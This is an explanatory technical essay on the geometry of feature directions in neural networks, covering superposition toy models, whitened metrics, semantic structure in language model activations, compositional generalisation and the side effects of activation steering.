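Angles under this metric reflect the correlation between feature strengths. If the strengths of f₁ and f₂ are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the covariance of the activations is exactly FFᵀ, so whitening makes the features perpendicular. If the strengths have a correlation of 0.5, the whitened features have a cosine of −0.5, which puts them 120 degrees apart. In general, for two features in a plane, the whitened cosine is minus the correlation of their strengths, whatever the original angle was. The whitened angle therefore depends on the dataset. If two features are perpendicular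 after whitening, we can conclude that their strengths are uncorrelated in that dataset, but we can't infer the angle between their original directions in the network.

In *Towards Atoms of Large Language Models* (2026), Hu, Cao and colleagues propose an "atomic inner product" for every layer, and it has the same difficulty. They require a model's basic features, or atoms, to be perpendicular and equal in length, which leads to G = (DDᵀ)⁻¹, the formula used above for f₁ and f₂. This works exactly only when there are as many atoms as dimensions. For larger dictionaries, they accept approximately perpendicular atoms.

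Since the atoms are not known in advance, Hu and colleagues estimated the metric from 100,000 activation vectors per layer, by whitening without subtracting the mean. They then measured the angles between activation vectors for 128 entities in models from the GPT, Pythia, Llama and Gemma families. The centre of the distribution was well away from 90 degrees under the dot product and about 90 degrees under the new metric. Their conclusion that the metric captures the underlying geometry of the representations seems too strong, because whitening produces angles near 90 degrees almost by construction. Independent draws from whitened data are typically close to perpendicular, as random directions are, whatever the network represents.

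Their more informative result is that sparse autoencoders trained without tying the encoder to the decoder still learned an encoder close to DᵀG, whose rows are the read directions Gdᵢ. The best linear readout has this form, up to scale, when the features' strengths are uncorrelated. The autoencoders therefore seem to have learned separate read and write directions, although their training didn't explicitly require it.

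### Whether the architecture favours a metric

Real networks may not permit arbitrary stretching. Cain's argument assumes that the next layer reads the activations linearly, and Hu and colleagues extend a similar argument to all hidden layers. But in most current transformers, each block normalises the residual stream before reading it, which roughly means dividing the activation vector by its length.

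Normalisation rules out most stretches. Suppose a network triples the second of two units before normalising to length 1. The vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) come out unchanged, so the next layer must not alter them, and a linear map that keeps both unchanged keeps every vector unchanged. But (1, 1) now becomes (0.32, 0.95) instead of (0.71, 0.71), and the next layer cannot correct it. Only rotations, reflections and uniform rescaling avoid this problem, and they all preserve angles. The objection therefore succeeds for the residual stream of a model that normalises this way. It does not affect the argument of Park and colleagues, whose activation vectors come after the last normalisation.

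In a layer of ReLU neurons, by contrast, rescaling the neurons can change the angle between two features, but features that share neurons continue to share them. Godfrey and colleagues proved that the neurons in such a layer can be reordered, and each rescaled by a positive factor, without changing the output if the outgoing weights are adjusted to match. For example, dividing the second neuron's activity by √3 and multiplying its outgoing weights by √3 turns f₂ into (1/2, 1/2), which is 45 degrees from f₁ instead of 60.

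Attention allows even more freedom to change angles. An attention head compares a query vector from one position in the text with key vectors from other positions, using dot products. Yao and colleagues show that these products stay the same if any invertible linear map is applied to the queries and its inverse transpose to the keys. Many models also rotate pairs of coordinates according to position. This restricts the permitted maps to rotating and rescaling each pair separately, which can still change angles.

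| Place in the network | Coordinate changes that preserve its function | Shared units | Angles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, read after normalisation | rotations, reflections, uniform rescaling | can change | fixed |
| ReLU neurons | reordering, positive rescaling of each neuron | fixed | can change |
| Queries and keys | any invertible map, or fewer with position rotations | can change | can change |

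Yao and colleagues suggest measuring the distance between two keys as the average squared change in attention scores when one replaces the other, taken over the queries the model actually produces. This distance does not depend on the coordinates. The same idea could apply to features elsewhere, where one could compare two write directions by how differently later layers respond to them.

Even in the residual stream, the ordinary angle between two features does not directly measure interference. It does affect the length of their sum, and normalisation divides by that length. Two features of strength 1 add up to a vector of length 1.41 if they are perpendicular and 1.73 if they are 60 degrees apart, so normalisation divides every reading by a larger number in the second case. But it divides all the readings by the same number, and whether one feature contaminates the reading of another still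 depends on the read directions that the next layer uses.

A simpler defence of measuring angles is that training produces one particular set of weights, and the angles in those weights are facts about that network. Yao and colleagues accept this, but point out that the angles may be specific to a single training run. If an equivalent set of weights would give different angles, researchers need to show that the angles recur across runs with different random starting points before attributing them to anything more general.

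## Why networks use non-orthogonal directions

Researchers have two main explanations for why trained networks use non-orthogonal directions. The first is that a network with more features than dimensions cannot give them all orthogonal directions. The second is that related features point in similar directions because the overlap makes the network more accurate or more efficient. If only the first explanation is right, interference is purely harmful, and the angle between two particular features is largely an accident of training. If the second is also right, the angles contain information about how the features are related.

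### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to find out when training leads to superposition. It takes a list z of m feature strengths, compresses it into n numbers, x = Wz, and estimates the original list from them:

ẑ = ReLU(Wᵀx + b) = ReLU(WᵀWz + b)

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction of one feature. The model uses the same direction to write and read a feature, so the dot product wᵢ·wⱼ gives the interference between features i and j. The bias b adds a constant to each reading, and a negative bias can cancel small amounts of interference.

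The features differ in sparsity and importance. Sparsity S is the probability that a feature is absent from an input. When a feature is present, its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. Importance Iᵢ weights feature i's squared error in the training loss, which is the sum of Iᵢ(zᵢ − ẑᵢ)² over all features.

In one experiment, the model had 20 features of decreasing importance and only five dimensions. When every feature was present in every input, the model gave perpendicular directions to the five most important features and ignored the other 15. As the features became sparser, it stored more of them in directions that were not perpendicular. A version without the ReLU stored only the top five, no matter how sparse the features were.

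The case of two features in one dimension shows why the ReLU matters. Suppose W = [1, −1], so the features point in opposite directions. If only the first is active, with strength 0.8, x = 0.8 and the readings are 0.8 and −0.8. The ReLU turns −0.8 into 0, so both readings are correct. The readings are wrong only when both features are active. For example, strengths of 0.8 and 0.5 give x = 0.3 and readings of 0.3 and 0. Without the ReLU, the readings would be wrong whenever either feature was active.

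Whether it pays to store both features depends on how often they occur together. Let p = 1 − S be the probability that a feature is active, and let I be the importance of the second feature relative to the first. With W = [1, −1] and no bias, the average loss is p²(1 + I)/6. The alternative W = [1, 0] reserves the dimension for the first feature and always guesses the average strength of the second, for a loss of I(p/3 − p²/4). Storing both is better when

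p < 4I/(2 + 5I)

If two features are equally important, each must therefore be active on less than about 57% of inputs. If the second is only a tenth as important as the first, the limit falls to 16%.

At the limit, the better W jumps from [1, 0] to [1, −1]. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They found similarly sharp boundaries when they trained ten models at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance.

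Larger toy models arranged their features in regular shapes. To identify these, Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, then calculated what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(ŵᵢ·wⱼ)²

Here ŵᵢ is wᵢ rescaled to length 1, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature of length 1 that is perpendicular to all the others has a value of 1. The values clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a shape.

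| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Share per feature | Cosines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | −1 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 | −0.5 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 | −0.33 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 | 0.31 and −0.81 |

Different shapes tended to lie in perpendicular subspaces, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Most of the cosines in the table are negative because, when only one feature is active, the ReLU removes negative interference and it causes no error.

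These shapes become distorted when some features are more common than others. Elhage and colleagues started with five features in two dimensions, each active on 5% of inputs, which formed a regular pentagon. When they made one feature more common, the others moved away from it. When they made it rarer, the others moved closer to it, until the model dropped it and arranged the remaining four as two opposite pairs. They suspect the neat geometry is at least partly peculiar to the toy model, and features in real networks do differ in frequency and importance.

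### How oblique the directions have to be

The Welch bound, introduced earlier, gives the least obliqueness that a lack of room can cause. To derive it, take m feature directions of length 1 in n dimensions and put all their cosines in an m-by-m table, C = DᵀD. The table has rank at most n, so at most n of its eigenvalues are non-zero. These add up to m, the sum of the diagonal, so their squares add up to at least m²/n. The squared entries of the table have the same total. Subtracting the m ones on the diagonal and dividing by the m(m − 1) other entries gives

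average squared cosine ≥ (m − n)/(n(m − 1))

The Welch bound is the square root of this, since the largest squared cosine can't be below the average.

For 73,728 directions in 2,304 dimensions, or 32 per dimension, the bound is a cosine of about 0.02, which is an angle of 88.8 degrees. Random directions are almost as good on average, with a typical cosine of about 0.021, and even the closest pair would have a cosine of only about 0.13. Fitting more directions than dimensions therefore requires, on its own, only slight non-orthogonality, even in a very overcomplete dictionary.

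However, the bound doesn't determine how the overlap is distributed among pairs of features. Suppose 60 features in 30 dimensions form 30 opposite pairs, with each pair perpendicular to the rest. The average squared cosine between different features is 1/59, the minimum, yet every feature has a cosine of −1 with its partner. A few large cosines are therefore consistent with a shortage of dimensions, but widespread positive cosines between related features are harder to explain that way.

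Nearly perpendicular directions are useful only if the network can still read the features. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* bounds the number of units needed to read them when at most k of m features are active at once.

| Readout | Number of units, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| Linear, within a fixed tolerance | k² log m is enough; (k²/log k) log(m/k) is necessary |
| Nonlinear, exact | k log(m/k) is enough |

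With either a linear or a nonlinear readout, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of units. The number of features active at once, k, is much more tightly constrained. Doubling k roughly quadruples the units needed for a linear readout but only about doubles those needed for a nonlinear one. The nonlinear readout finds the feature strengths with the smallest total magnitude that would produce the observed activation vector.

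The proof that k² log m units are enough uses random directions. With about 4 ln(m)/μ² units, there are m directions whose pairwise cosines are all below μ. If no feature's strength exceeds 1, then k active features can change any reading by at most kμ, so setting μ = ε/k keeps every error below ε.

This guarantee is weak in practice. With 73,728 features and 2,304 units, it ensures errors stay below 0.5 only if at most three features are active. But it covers the worst case, in which all the interference pushes a reading in the same direction. If the interference has random signs, 50 active features of strength 1 typically change a reading by only about 0.15.

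The lower bound applies to every choice of read and write directions. The dot products between each feature's read direction and every feature's write direction form a table whose diagonal entries must be close to 1 and whose rank is at most the number of units. A table of low rank can't have such a diagonal and tiny entries everywhere else. The same is true of any large enough subset of the features, so some feature must receive substantial interference from at least 2k others. At least k of those push its reading in the same direction, and when they are active together, the error exceeds the tolerance. For features that are either on or off, adding a bias and an activation function to the readout does not significantly increase capacity.

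### When interference helps

Interference counts as an error in the capacity bounds, and also in the toy model when its features are independent. But features in real data often occur together. Elhage and colleagues found that their model represented such features in perpendicular directions when there was enough room, placed them close together when there was less, and merged them into a single direction when there was less still. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

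In one experiment, models were trained on three pairs of features. The two features in a pair were always active or inactive together, but their strengths were independent. When the features were sparse, the six directions pointed to the corners of a hexagon, with paired features next to each other. When the features were common, the models used one direction per pair to represent the sum of the two features and lost the difference between them.

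Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap between correlated features can make a reconstruction more accurate, an effect they call constructive interference. Suppose two words always appear together, each with strength 1, and the model stores both in one dimension with W = [1/√2, 1/√2]. When the words appear, x = √2 and each reading is 1, with half coming from the word itself and half from its partner. The model therefore recovers both words exactly, without needing a ReLU.

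Prieto and colleagues tested whether this happens with realistic correlations by training autoencoders on text from Wikipedia. They chose the 10,000 most common words after removing function words such as prepositions. Each input was a list of 10,000 zeros and ones that recorded only which of these words appeared in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The autoencoder had the same form as the toy model, ReLU(WᵀWz + b), and was trained to compress the list into a few hundred dimensions and rebuild it. The features are the words, so their true directions are the columns of W.

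With 200 dimensions, the directions formed clusters of related words, such as sports, verbs and names. Within a cluster of scientific words, medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology formed smaller clusters. In a model with 1,000 dimensions, the months formed a circle in calendar order, which mirrored how often they appeared together in the text. Seasonal words lay near the matching months. As a result, "December" raised the reading of "Christmas". A passage that mentioned all twelve months hardly affected that reading, because directions spread around a circle nearly cancel out.

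The ReLU still helped, because the correlations in real text are too complicated for a few hundred dimensions to capture exactly, which leaves some harmful interference. When "Christmas" appeared alone, the model gave it a strength of only 0.2 instead of 1. Related words supplied much of the rest when they appeared with it. When they appeared without "Christmas", a negative bias and the ReLU kept the strength of "Christmas" low.

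The clusters were weaker in a model with 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues trained it with weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. Their explanation is that relying on correlations can take smaller weights than using a ReLU to remove interference. A model that uses a ReLU this way needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so its squared weights add up to roughly the number of features. A model that relies on correlations can reconstruct data in an n-dimensional subspace with squared weights that add up to only n. In the example of two words that always appear together, the sum is 1 with a shared direction and 2 with perpendicular ones.

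Alignment therefore depends on both how much the model has to compress its features and which features are correlated. The earlier experiment on twelve artificial months also had a stage between the circle and the perpendicular directions. With six to ten units, the months formed opposite pairs, as in the toy model with independent features.

Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters and circles with text from other websites, and in a small transformer that they trained to list the words that had appeared so far. All of these models were trained to record which words appeared, a task that makes co-occurrence unusually important. In a language model that predicts the next word, other factors also affect whether features are placed near each other or kept apart.

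### Related concepts in language models

Large language models have similar directions for related concepts. Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026), in *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, compared the activations of two Llama models with a survey in which 1,750 Americans rated 360 words on scales such as soft–hard and beautiful–ugly. Each word received an average of 24 ratings per scale, and the comparison used 32 of these scales.

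Kozlowski and Boutyline constructed a direction for each scale from ten pairs of opposites, such as "good" and "bad" or "great" and "terrible". For each pair, they subtracted the model's average activation vector for one word from its average vector for the other, then averaged the ten differences. They also obtained a vector for each of the 360 words and measured its position along each direction. These positions correlated with the human ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just over 0.3 to more than 0.8.

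The angles between the directions also matched the survey. When people tended to rate the same words as both beautiful and soft, the corresponding directions tended to have a positive cosine. Three perpendicular axes accounted for more than 45% of the variance among the 32 directions in the 3-billion-parameter model and more than 33% in the 70-billion-parameter model. If the 32 directions had been perpendicular and equally long, any three would have accounted for about 9%. Because of this overlap, adding one direction to a model's activations also changed its ratings on scales with similar directions.

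A shortage of dimensions can't explain these results. The activation spaces have 3,072 and 8,192 dimensions, so fitting the features in would require only tiny cosines between their directions, and there would be no reason for those cosines to match human ratings.

However, the directions may not be the models' own features. Suppose a model has three perpendicular features for being good, being pretty and being soft to the touch. The difference between "beautiful" and "ugly" might combine "good" with "pretty", and the difference between "soft" and "hard" might combine "good" with "soft to the touch". If the components are equally strong, the two differences have a cosine of 1/2 even though the features are perpendicular. Kozlowski and Boutyline found that the main axis in both the survey and the models ran from positive to negative evaluation, which fits this possibility. Their study is strong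 evidence that concepts overlap in a meaningful way, but weaker evidence that a model's most basic features overlap.

Features found by sparse autoencoders (SAEs) raise the same question without depending on scales chosen in advance. A researcher at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, argues that the superposition hypothesis does not explain the geometry of these features. The argument begins with a thought experiment in which someone is given a perfect description of every feature and of when each one is active, then rebuilds the activation space by assigning the features random directions. If superposition explained everything important about the space, the rebuilt space should be as useful to the network as the original.

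The researcher expects the copy to be much less useful, because it would lose the structure in the original directions. The days of the week would no longer lie on a circle in order. Two-dimensional maps of SAE features, which normally group them by meaning, would look random. Larger dictionaries often split one feature into several narrower ones, and the researcher sees this as further evidence that a feature's location is related to its meaning.

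According to the post from Apollo Research, a better theory might extend superposition with an account of where features are located, or replace superposition. An SAE might find directions for "blue things" and "boats" just because sentences about each topic cluster together in a space organised by meaning. The clusters would then be real, but the network would not build its representation from them.

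A later reviewer of the post agreed that meaningful cosines conflict with the idea that features are non-orthogonal only because there isn't enough space. The reviewer objected only to a concession that the description could also include the correlations between features, calling it "giving the entire game away" because the full set of correlations is nearly equivalent to the directions themselves.

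The reviewer's objection is partly right. In the Wikipedia experiment, correlations between words were enough to produce both the clusters and the circle of months. But correlations alone don't determine the directions, since the twelve artificial months had three different arrangements depending on the size of the layer. The dispute also depends on how broadly one defines the superposition hypothesis. If it is only the claim that features outnumber dimensions and have arbitrary, nearly perpendicular directions, the evidence from SAEs contradicts it. Elhage and colleagues had a broader theory in mind, since their toy model already placed correlated features side by side.

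### Telling the explanations apart

If features are independent and equally important, having too few dimensions doesn't favor placing any particular pair close together. Which pairs are close should then vary between networks trained from different random starting points. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto et al., 2026) tested this with small networks that had to identify which of several classes had the most evidence in the input. A narrow middle layer forced the class directions to overlap.

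They used three kinds of input. In the first, the evidence for each class was independent. In the second, classes came in pairs that were active together. In the third, the classes formed a ring in which neighbours were often active together. For each kind, they trained ten networks, listed the cosines between all pairs of classes in each network, and calculated the correlation between the lists for every pair of networks. A correlation of 1 means the same classes are close together in both networks, while 0 means that how close two classes are in one network doesn't help predict how close they are in the other.

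| Classes and dimensions | Independent | Paired | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 classes, 2 dimensions | 0.18 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 30 classes, 10 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.26 | 0.88 |
| 90 classes, 30 dimensions | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.80 |

The shared angles made attacks on one network more likely to work on others. Stevinson and colleagues made small changes to inputs that caused one network to misclassify them, then tried the altered inputs on other networks. These attacks worked on another network 98% of the time with the ring, but only 5% with independent inputs.

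Correlations can make feature angles reproducible, but correlated features don't always become similar. In the paired condition, the two members of a pair became perpendicular, which makes sense because a network that has to decide which of two active classes is stronger must avoid confusing them. In the Wikipedia experiment, by contrast, one word's presence was helpful evidence for another. Agreement across runs therefore rules out a purely accidental arrangement, but determining whether related features are aligned requires the sign of the cosines.

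A more direct test is to give the network enough room for perpendicular directions. Stevinson and colleagues trained image classifiers with a narrow layer just before the output. On a dataset with 100 classes, separately trained classifiers agreed closely on the angles between class directions, both when this layer had 20 dimensions (a correlation of 0.89) and when it had 100 (0.92). With 100 dimensions, every class could have had its own perpendicular direction, so lack of room can't explain the shared pattern. The overlap was small, with an average absolute cosine of 0.06.

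A network may use far fewer dimensions than it has units. Stevinson and colleagues also trained ten-class classifiers with no narrow layer, so they had 384 dimensions throughout. Capturing 95% of the variance in the activations took 29 dimensions with weak weight decay and six with strong weight decay. Training can therefore compress a wide network's features into non-orthogonal directions, so a test that adds units should also check how many dimensions the activations occupy.

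Experiments can also separate similarity in meaning from the statistics of the task. In the ten-class classifiers, related classes such as cats and dogs had similar directions across runs. Stevinson and colleagues repeated the experiment with a classifier that had already trained on millions of other images and made almost no mistakes. Its classes were about equally spaced, in an order that varied from run to run. Cats and dogs were as related in meaning as before, so the earlier alignment probably came from how often the weaker classifiers confused them.

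When the true features are known, researchers can also compare how well a network recovers a feature when it is active alone and when the features that usually occur with it are active too. Prieto and colleagues found that their autoencoder barely recovered the word "Beatles" by itself, but interference from other words improved its recovery in 81% of the passages that contained it. If interference were only noise, the autoencoder should have recovered "Beatles" best when no other words were present.

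Most words needed more than correlations. In a model with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found that a linear readout could recover the 522 most frequent words reasonably well, but another 4,073 needed a nonlinear one. Both explanations therefore apply within the same network. They can also apply to the same word, since "Beatles" also depended on the ReLU to prevent false readings.

Some apparent alignment has a different cause. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to predict the compass direction from one American city to another. Each pair of cities appeared only once in the data, so no two cities were correlated, but the network's vectors for the cities still contained a map of the United States. A linear probe explained 98% of the variance in the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on.

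Nearby cities had similar vectors because solving the task required the cities' coordinates. Keeping only the directions for the coordinates reduced the network's accuracy from 98% to 93%, while removing those directions reduced it to 22%. The features here are the two coordinates, and the network represents each city as a combination of them. The similarity between two cities' vectors therefore does not show that the network has two non-orthogonal features, one for each city.

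## What orthogonal directions make possible

Overlap between related features can help a network rebuild its input, as it did in the Wikipedia autoencoders. But when features have orthogonal directions, changing one leaves the dot-product readings of all the others unchanged. This could help a network recognise familiar things in unfamiliar combinations, and could help researchers change one feature of a model without disturbing the rest.

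### Recognising new combinations

Photographs of a cat sitting on a person are common and the reverse is rare, but a good image model should recognise the person and the cat in both. Researchers call this ability compositional generalisation. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026) argues that a model can have this ability only if its directions for different concepts are perpendicular.

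Their argument concerns an encoder, a network that turns each image into a vector called an embedding. Every image has a value for each of k concepts, such as colour and shape. In the proof, each concept has two possible values, such as red and blue. A separate linear readout for each concept takes a weighted sum of the embedding's units and uses it to choose a value. The readouts learn from some of the 2ᵏ combinations and then have to classify all of them. The argument has five premises:

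1. The readouts are linear, and the encoder stays fixed while they learn.
2. The readouts learn by gradient descent with cross-entropy loss, the standard method for classifiers. If a linear boundary can separate the training examples, this method ends up placing it as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side.
3. Divisibility: for every combination of values, the embedding space contains a point that the readouts would assign to it.
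4. Transferability: after learning from any valid training set, the readouts classify every combination correctly.
5. Stability: readouts from different valid training sets give the same probabilities for every input.

The proof works for two definitions of a valid training set. The set can consist of any 2ᵏ⁻¹ + 1 combinations, which is just over half of the total, or of one combination plus the k others that each differ from it in a single concept.

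From these premises, Uselis and colleagues prove that each embedding is a sum of one vector per concept. Changing red to blue therefore shifts the embedding by the same vector whatever the shape. They also prove that the shift for colour is perpendicular to the shift for shape. The result does not constrain the angle between the vectors for two values of the same concept, such as red and blue.

The proof relies on training sets in which only one example has a particular value. Suppose the readouts learn from a red square, a blue square and a red circle. The blue square is the only blue example, so it is the blue example nearest to the colour boundary. If we scale the colour reading to be −1 for the nearest red example and 1 for the nearest blue one, the blue square has a reading of 1. Every combination is the only example of its colour in some valid training set, and stability makes the readout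 the same for all these sets, so every blue image must have a colour reading of 1 and every red image a reading of −1.

The colour readout's weight vector, w, points along the shortest line between the blue square and any red example or weighted average of red examples. By comparing training sets, Uselis and colleagues show that this line must end at the red square, which differs only in colour. The shift from red to blue is therefore a multiple of w, for circles as well as squares. The shift from a change in shape doesn't alter the colour reading, so it is perpendicular to w.

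An example shows how much of this depends on stability. Let the embeddings be (0, 0) for a red square, (2, 0) for a blue square, (0.5, 1.94) for a red circle and (2.5, 1.94) for a blue circle. Each embedding is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, but the colour and shape directions are 75.5 degrees apart instead of orthogonal. The table gives the colour readings when one circle is missing from the training set.

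| Image | Blue circle missing | Red circle missing |
|---|---|---|
| Red square | −1 | −1 |
| Blue square | 1 | 1 |
| Red circle | −1 | −0.5 |
| Blue circle | 1 | 1.5 |

Negative readings mean red, so both readouts classify all four images correctly. By symmetry, the same is true when one of the squares is missing. Only stability fails, because the red circle's reading depends on the training set. If the vectors were 60 degrees apart, a readout trained without the red circle would give it a reading of 0, which indicates neither color. At smaller angles, it would classify the red circle as blue.

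In this example, the directions only need to be not too oblique for answers on new combinations to be correct. They must be exactly perpendicular only if stability is also required. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation that may hold only approximately in practice, and show that without it even linearity can fail. They also note that correct readouts still exist when the directions are linear but oblique, although standard training may not find them. The requirement in their title therefore holds for a demanding definition of generalisation and a particular way of training.

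The argument also gives a reason to prefer the dot product when measuring angles. Gradient descent places the readout's boundary as far as possible from the examples in Euclidean distance, so stretching the embeddings before training would produce a different readout.

The result is also compatible with superposition. Uselis and colleagues separately prove that linear readouts need at least k dimensions to recognise every combination of k concepts. A network in superposition can store more features than it has dimensions only because the features are sparse. Every object has both a colour and a shape, so these concepts are not sparse.

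### How close vision models come

Uselis and colleagues tested models from the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families on three sets of images that vary several concepts systematically. One of these, dSprites, varies a simple figure's shape, size, colour, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. They estimated a vector for each concept value by averaging the embeddings of all images that share it. They then measured how well sums of these vectors matched the embeddings:

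R² = 1 − (squared distance from the embeddings to the sums) / (squared distance from the embeddings to their mean)

A score of 1 means that the embeddings are perfectly linear. The models scored 0.4 to 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. They came closer to the prediction about angles. The average cosine between directions for different concepts was 0.09 to 0.12 (an angle of about 85 to 83 degrees), compared with 0.32 (about 71 degrees) in an untrained encoder.

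The R² scores depend heavily on a decision to whiten the embeddings first. Suppose the concept vectors explain all the variance in one direction, where it is 100, and none in a perpendicular direction, where it is 1. The ordinary R² is 100/101, or 0.99. Whitening gives both directions a variance of 1, which lowers the score to 0.5. Uselis and colleagues give a similar example in which the embeddings contain no information about one of two concepts, yet R² is 0.991 before whitening and 0.564 after. In another example, where the representation is partly linear, whitening lowers the score from 0.813 to 0.509.

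Perfectly linear embeddings still score 1 after whitening, because whitening is a linear map, and applying a linear map to a sum gives the same result as applying it to each part and adding the results. Whitening also stops one dominant concept from hiding a failure to represent the others. After whitening, concept vectors that score 0.5 may miss much less than half of the original variance.

To test generalisation, Uselis and colleagues trained readouts on 10% of the combinations and measured their accuracy on unseen combinations. Models with a higher R² were more accurate, and the untrained encoder did poorly on both. This connects generalisation with linearity, but it is not evidence that perpendicular directions help, because the four embeddings in the example above would have an R² of 1 even though their directions are oblique.

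### How steering one feature changes another

Suppose f₁ and f₂ are feature directions of length 1, and a later layer measures the second feature by taking the dot product with f₂. Steering the model by adding αf₁ to the activation vector x changes that reading by

f₂·(x + αf₁) − f₂·x = α cos(f₁, f₂)

For example, let f₁ = (1, 0), f₂ = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). The reading of f₂ is its dot product with x, which is 2. Adding 5f₁ moves x to (7, 1) and raises the reading to 5, an increase of 5 × 0.6. If f₂ were perpendicular to f₁, its reading would stay the same. This calculation assumes that the network reads each feature along its write direction, but the network may instead use read directions that cancel the interference.

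*Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) reports side effects that follow this pattern. Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline studied token embeddings, the vectors that represent words at a language model's input, in Gemma 3 models with 1, 12 and 27 billion parameters. As in the later study of Llama activations, they built directions for scales such as kind–cruel from pairs of opposites. They moved a word's vector along one of 28 scales by 35% of its length, restored the original length, and asked the model where the word fell on the other scales. Moving "winter" towards "beautiful", for example, also made the model more likely to call winter kind.

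These side effects grew in proportion to the cosine between the two scales' directions. For the most closely aligned scales, the average effect was about 10 percentage points in the smallest model. The larger models showed the same pattern with smaller effects, and the relationship was somewhat weaker in Llama and Qwen models. However, like the Llama directions, these directions may share a component for "good", in which case some of the side effects would come from changing "good" directly rather than from interference between separate features.

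The effects of steering inside the network are harder to predict from the angles between directions. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) added directions for behaviours such as thoroughness to a middle layer of three models. Another language model scored the resulting text from 1 to 4 on each of 67 behaviours. Between 33% and 50% of the pairs of behaviours they tested showed a significant side effect, typically of 0.20 to 0.25 points. Adding random directions changed the scores by only about 0.007 points.

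The cosine between two steering directions explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best alternative similarity measure explained 23%. One reason is that the cosine is the same whichever of the two directions is used for steering, but the side effects differ. Steering one of the Gemma models towards thoroughness made it disclose more uncertainty, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects both ways, 18 to 26% had effects with opposite signs.

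Separate read and write directions can produce such an asymmetry. Suppose the network reads f₁ and f₂ from the example above with r₁ = (1, −1) and r₂ = (0.5, 0.875). Each feature still raises its own reading by 1, but adding f₁ now raises the second feature's reading by 0.5, while adding f₂ lowers the first feature's reading by 0.2, and neither change can be predicted from the cosine of 0.6 between f₁ and f₂.

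Ong and colleagues predicted side effects better by taking later layers into account. They used ordinary text to estimate how a steering direction would change over the next few layers, then applied a linear probe for each behaviour. Without steering the model, they correctly predicted the sign of 68 to 78% of the side effects that their method flagged. They also found that steering could affect refusals even when the steering direction had a low cosine with the refusal direction. Orthogonal steering directions therefore don't guarantee safety, even if they remove one source of interference.

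### Training a model to have nearly orthogonal features

A more direct way to test the benefits of orthogonality is to change the angles and see what happens. Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026), in *Superposition Without Interference?*, did this with Gemma 2 2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters. They started with a sparse autoencoder that had a dictionary of 65,536 directions and kept only the 20 strongest on each input. They trained it further on maths problems while adding a penalty to its loss:

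λ Σᵢ<ⱼ (dᵢ·dⱼ)²

The sum covers the entries on one side of the diagonal of DᵀD, the table of dot products between all the directions. To save computation, each training step used a random sample of 1,024 directions. Miller and colleagues then froze the dictionary and inserted the autoencoder halfway through the model, so that all information had to pass through it. Finally, they trained the model's attention layers and the rest of the autoencoder to work with the frozen dictionary.

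Their theoretical argument compares an ideal intervention, which changes one feature alone, with the actual effect on the model's output probabilities. They assume that the network reads features by dot product and that k randomly chosen features are active, with independent strengths that have mean zero and variance σ². For an intervention of size δ, the average squared error is at most

½‖A‖²(m − 1)μ(kσ² + δ²)

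Here m is the number of features and μ is the average squared cosine between them. A is the matrix that turns feature strengths into output scores, and ‖A‖ is the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector. Lowering μ lowers the upper bound on the error, though the actual error may already be well below that bound.

No penalty can reduce this limit to zero in an overcomplete dictionary. By the Welch bound, (m − 1)μ is at least m/n − 1, which is about 27 for 65,536 directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. Even with the best possible arrangement, adding one feature at strength 1 would typically change each of the other dot products by about 0.02. The autoencoder discards most changes of that size because it keeps only the 20 strongest features. The penalty helps by removing the larger overlaps.

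Miller and colleagues compared four versions of the model, with λ set to 0, 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁴. The four versions did not differ significantly in accuracy on GSM8K, a benchmark of school maths problems. The dot products between directions were largest without the penalty and fell steadily as λ increased. Miller and colleagues conclude that features do not tend towards orthogonality unless training encourages it.

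To test interventions, they found 12 features for male first names and swapped one for another while the model solved 30 maths problems. The model used the new name 74.9% of the time with the strictest penalty and 62.2% without it, and its accuracy did not change significantly. When they replaced the feature for "Mike" with one for words beginning with "aqua", the model wrote about Aquaman and still got the answer right. The penalty also made name swaps more successful in Llama 3.2 1B, again without a significant change in accuracy.

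The rate of successful swaps measures how well the intended change worked, not how little else changed. Two other measures address side effects more directly. One is the share of the original answer's text that survived in the new answer, in the same order. The other is the difference between the sets of features the model used in the two answers.

| Penalty λ | Text preserved | Difference in features |
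|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.763 | 0.222 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 0.746 | 0.254 |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.730 | 0.235 |
| 10⁻⁴ | 0.773 | 0.214 |

The strictest penalty improved both measures slightly, but it left the autoencoder using only about two-thirds as many features. The weaker penalties made both measures worse. The task was also a fairly easy test of isolation, because changing a person's name should not affect the arithmetic. There is good evidence that orthogonality makes the intended change more reliable, but weaker evidence that it reduces side effects.

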